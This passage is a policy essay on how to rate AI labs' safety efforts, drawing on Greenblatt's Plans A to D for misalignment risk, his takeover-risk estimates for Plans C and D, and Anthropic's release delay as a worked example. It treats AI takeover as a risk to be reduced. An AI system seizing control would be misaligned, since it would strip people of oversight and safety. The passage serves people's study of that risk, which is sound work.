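Some steps depend on what governments and rivals are willing to do. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025).

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race | Perhaps ten years |
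| B | The US government, which makes a longer lead for American companies a top priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which will spend much of its lead on safety with little help from government | Two to nine months |
| D | Perhaps 10 to 30 people inside a leading company that doesn't take the danger very seriously | Very little |

Greenblatt's plans suggest a fairer demand than requiring a worldwide halt or only requiring a lab to be better than its worst competitor, though he wrote about what people should prepare for and didn't propose a way to rate labs. An assessor could ask whether a lab is doing what the current level of will allows, and what it has committed to do if that level rises. Amodei similarly sorts the steps in his proposal by whether they require one company, the industry or the whole world to act.

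A lab could easily abuse such a standard by claiming that the world isn't ready for more caution when its own executives are the ones who are unwilling, so an assessor has to ask whose will is missing. No company can create an international treaty by itself, but the difference between Plan C and Plan D is mostly up to the company. Greenblatt roughly estimates the risk of AI takeover at 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. On those figures, a leading lab that decides to use its lead for safety work raises the odds of avoiding takeover from about 1.2:1 to 4:1, a gain of 1.7 bits.

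A lab can also influence how willing other people are to act, by lobbying for or against laws and by telling the public how dangerous it thinks its systems are. The standard should therefore cover those efforts. Otherwise a lab could lower the standard it is judged by if it persuaded governments that nothing more is possible.

The amount of will can also fall, and a standard that fell with it would drift as NASA's did. One remedy is to write the demands for each plan in advance and let outsiders decide which plan applies. The bar for safety would stay the same under every plan, so a lab that did everything possible under Plan C could earn a good grade for effort, and everyone could still see that its systems were too dangerous.

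Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks shows how such a grade might work. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay used nearly half of it, which is close to what Plan C calls for. If the lead was nine months, the delay used about a sixth. An assessor would need to know the size of the lead and how much safety work Anthropic did during the delay, and Anthropic could let METR publish both.
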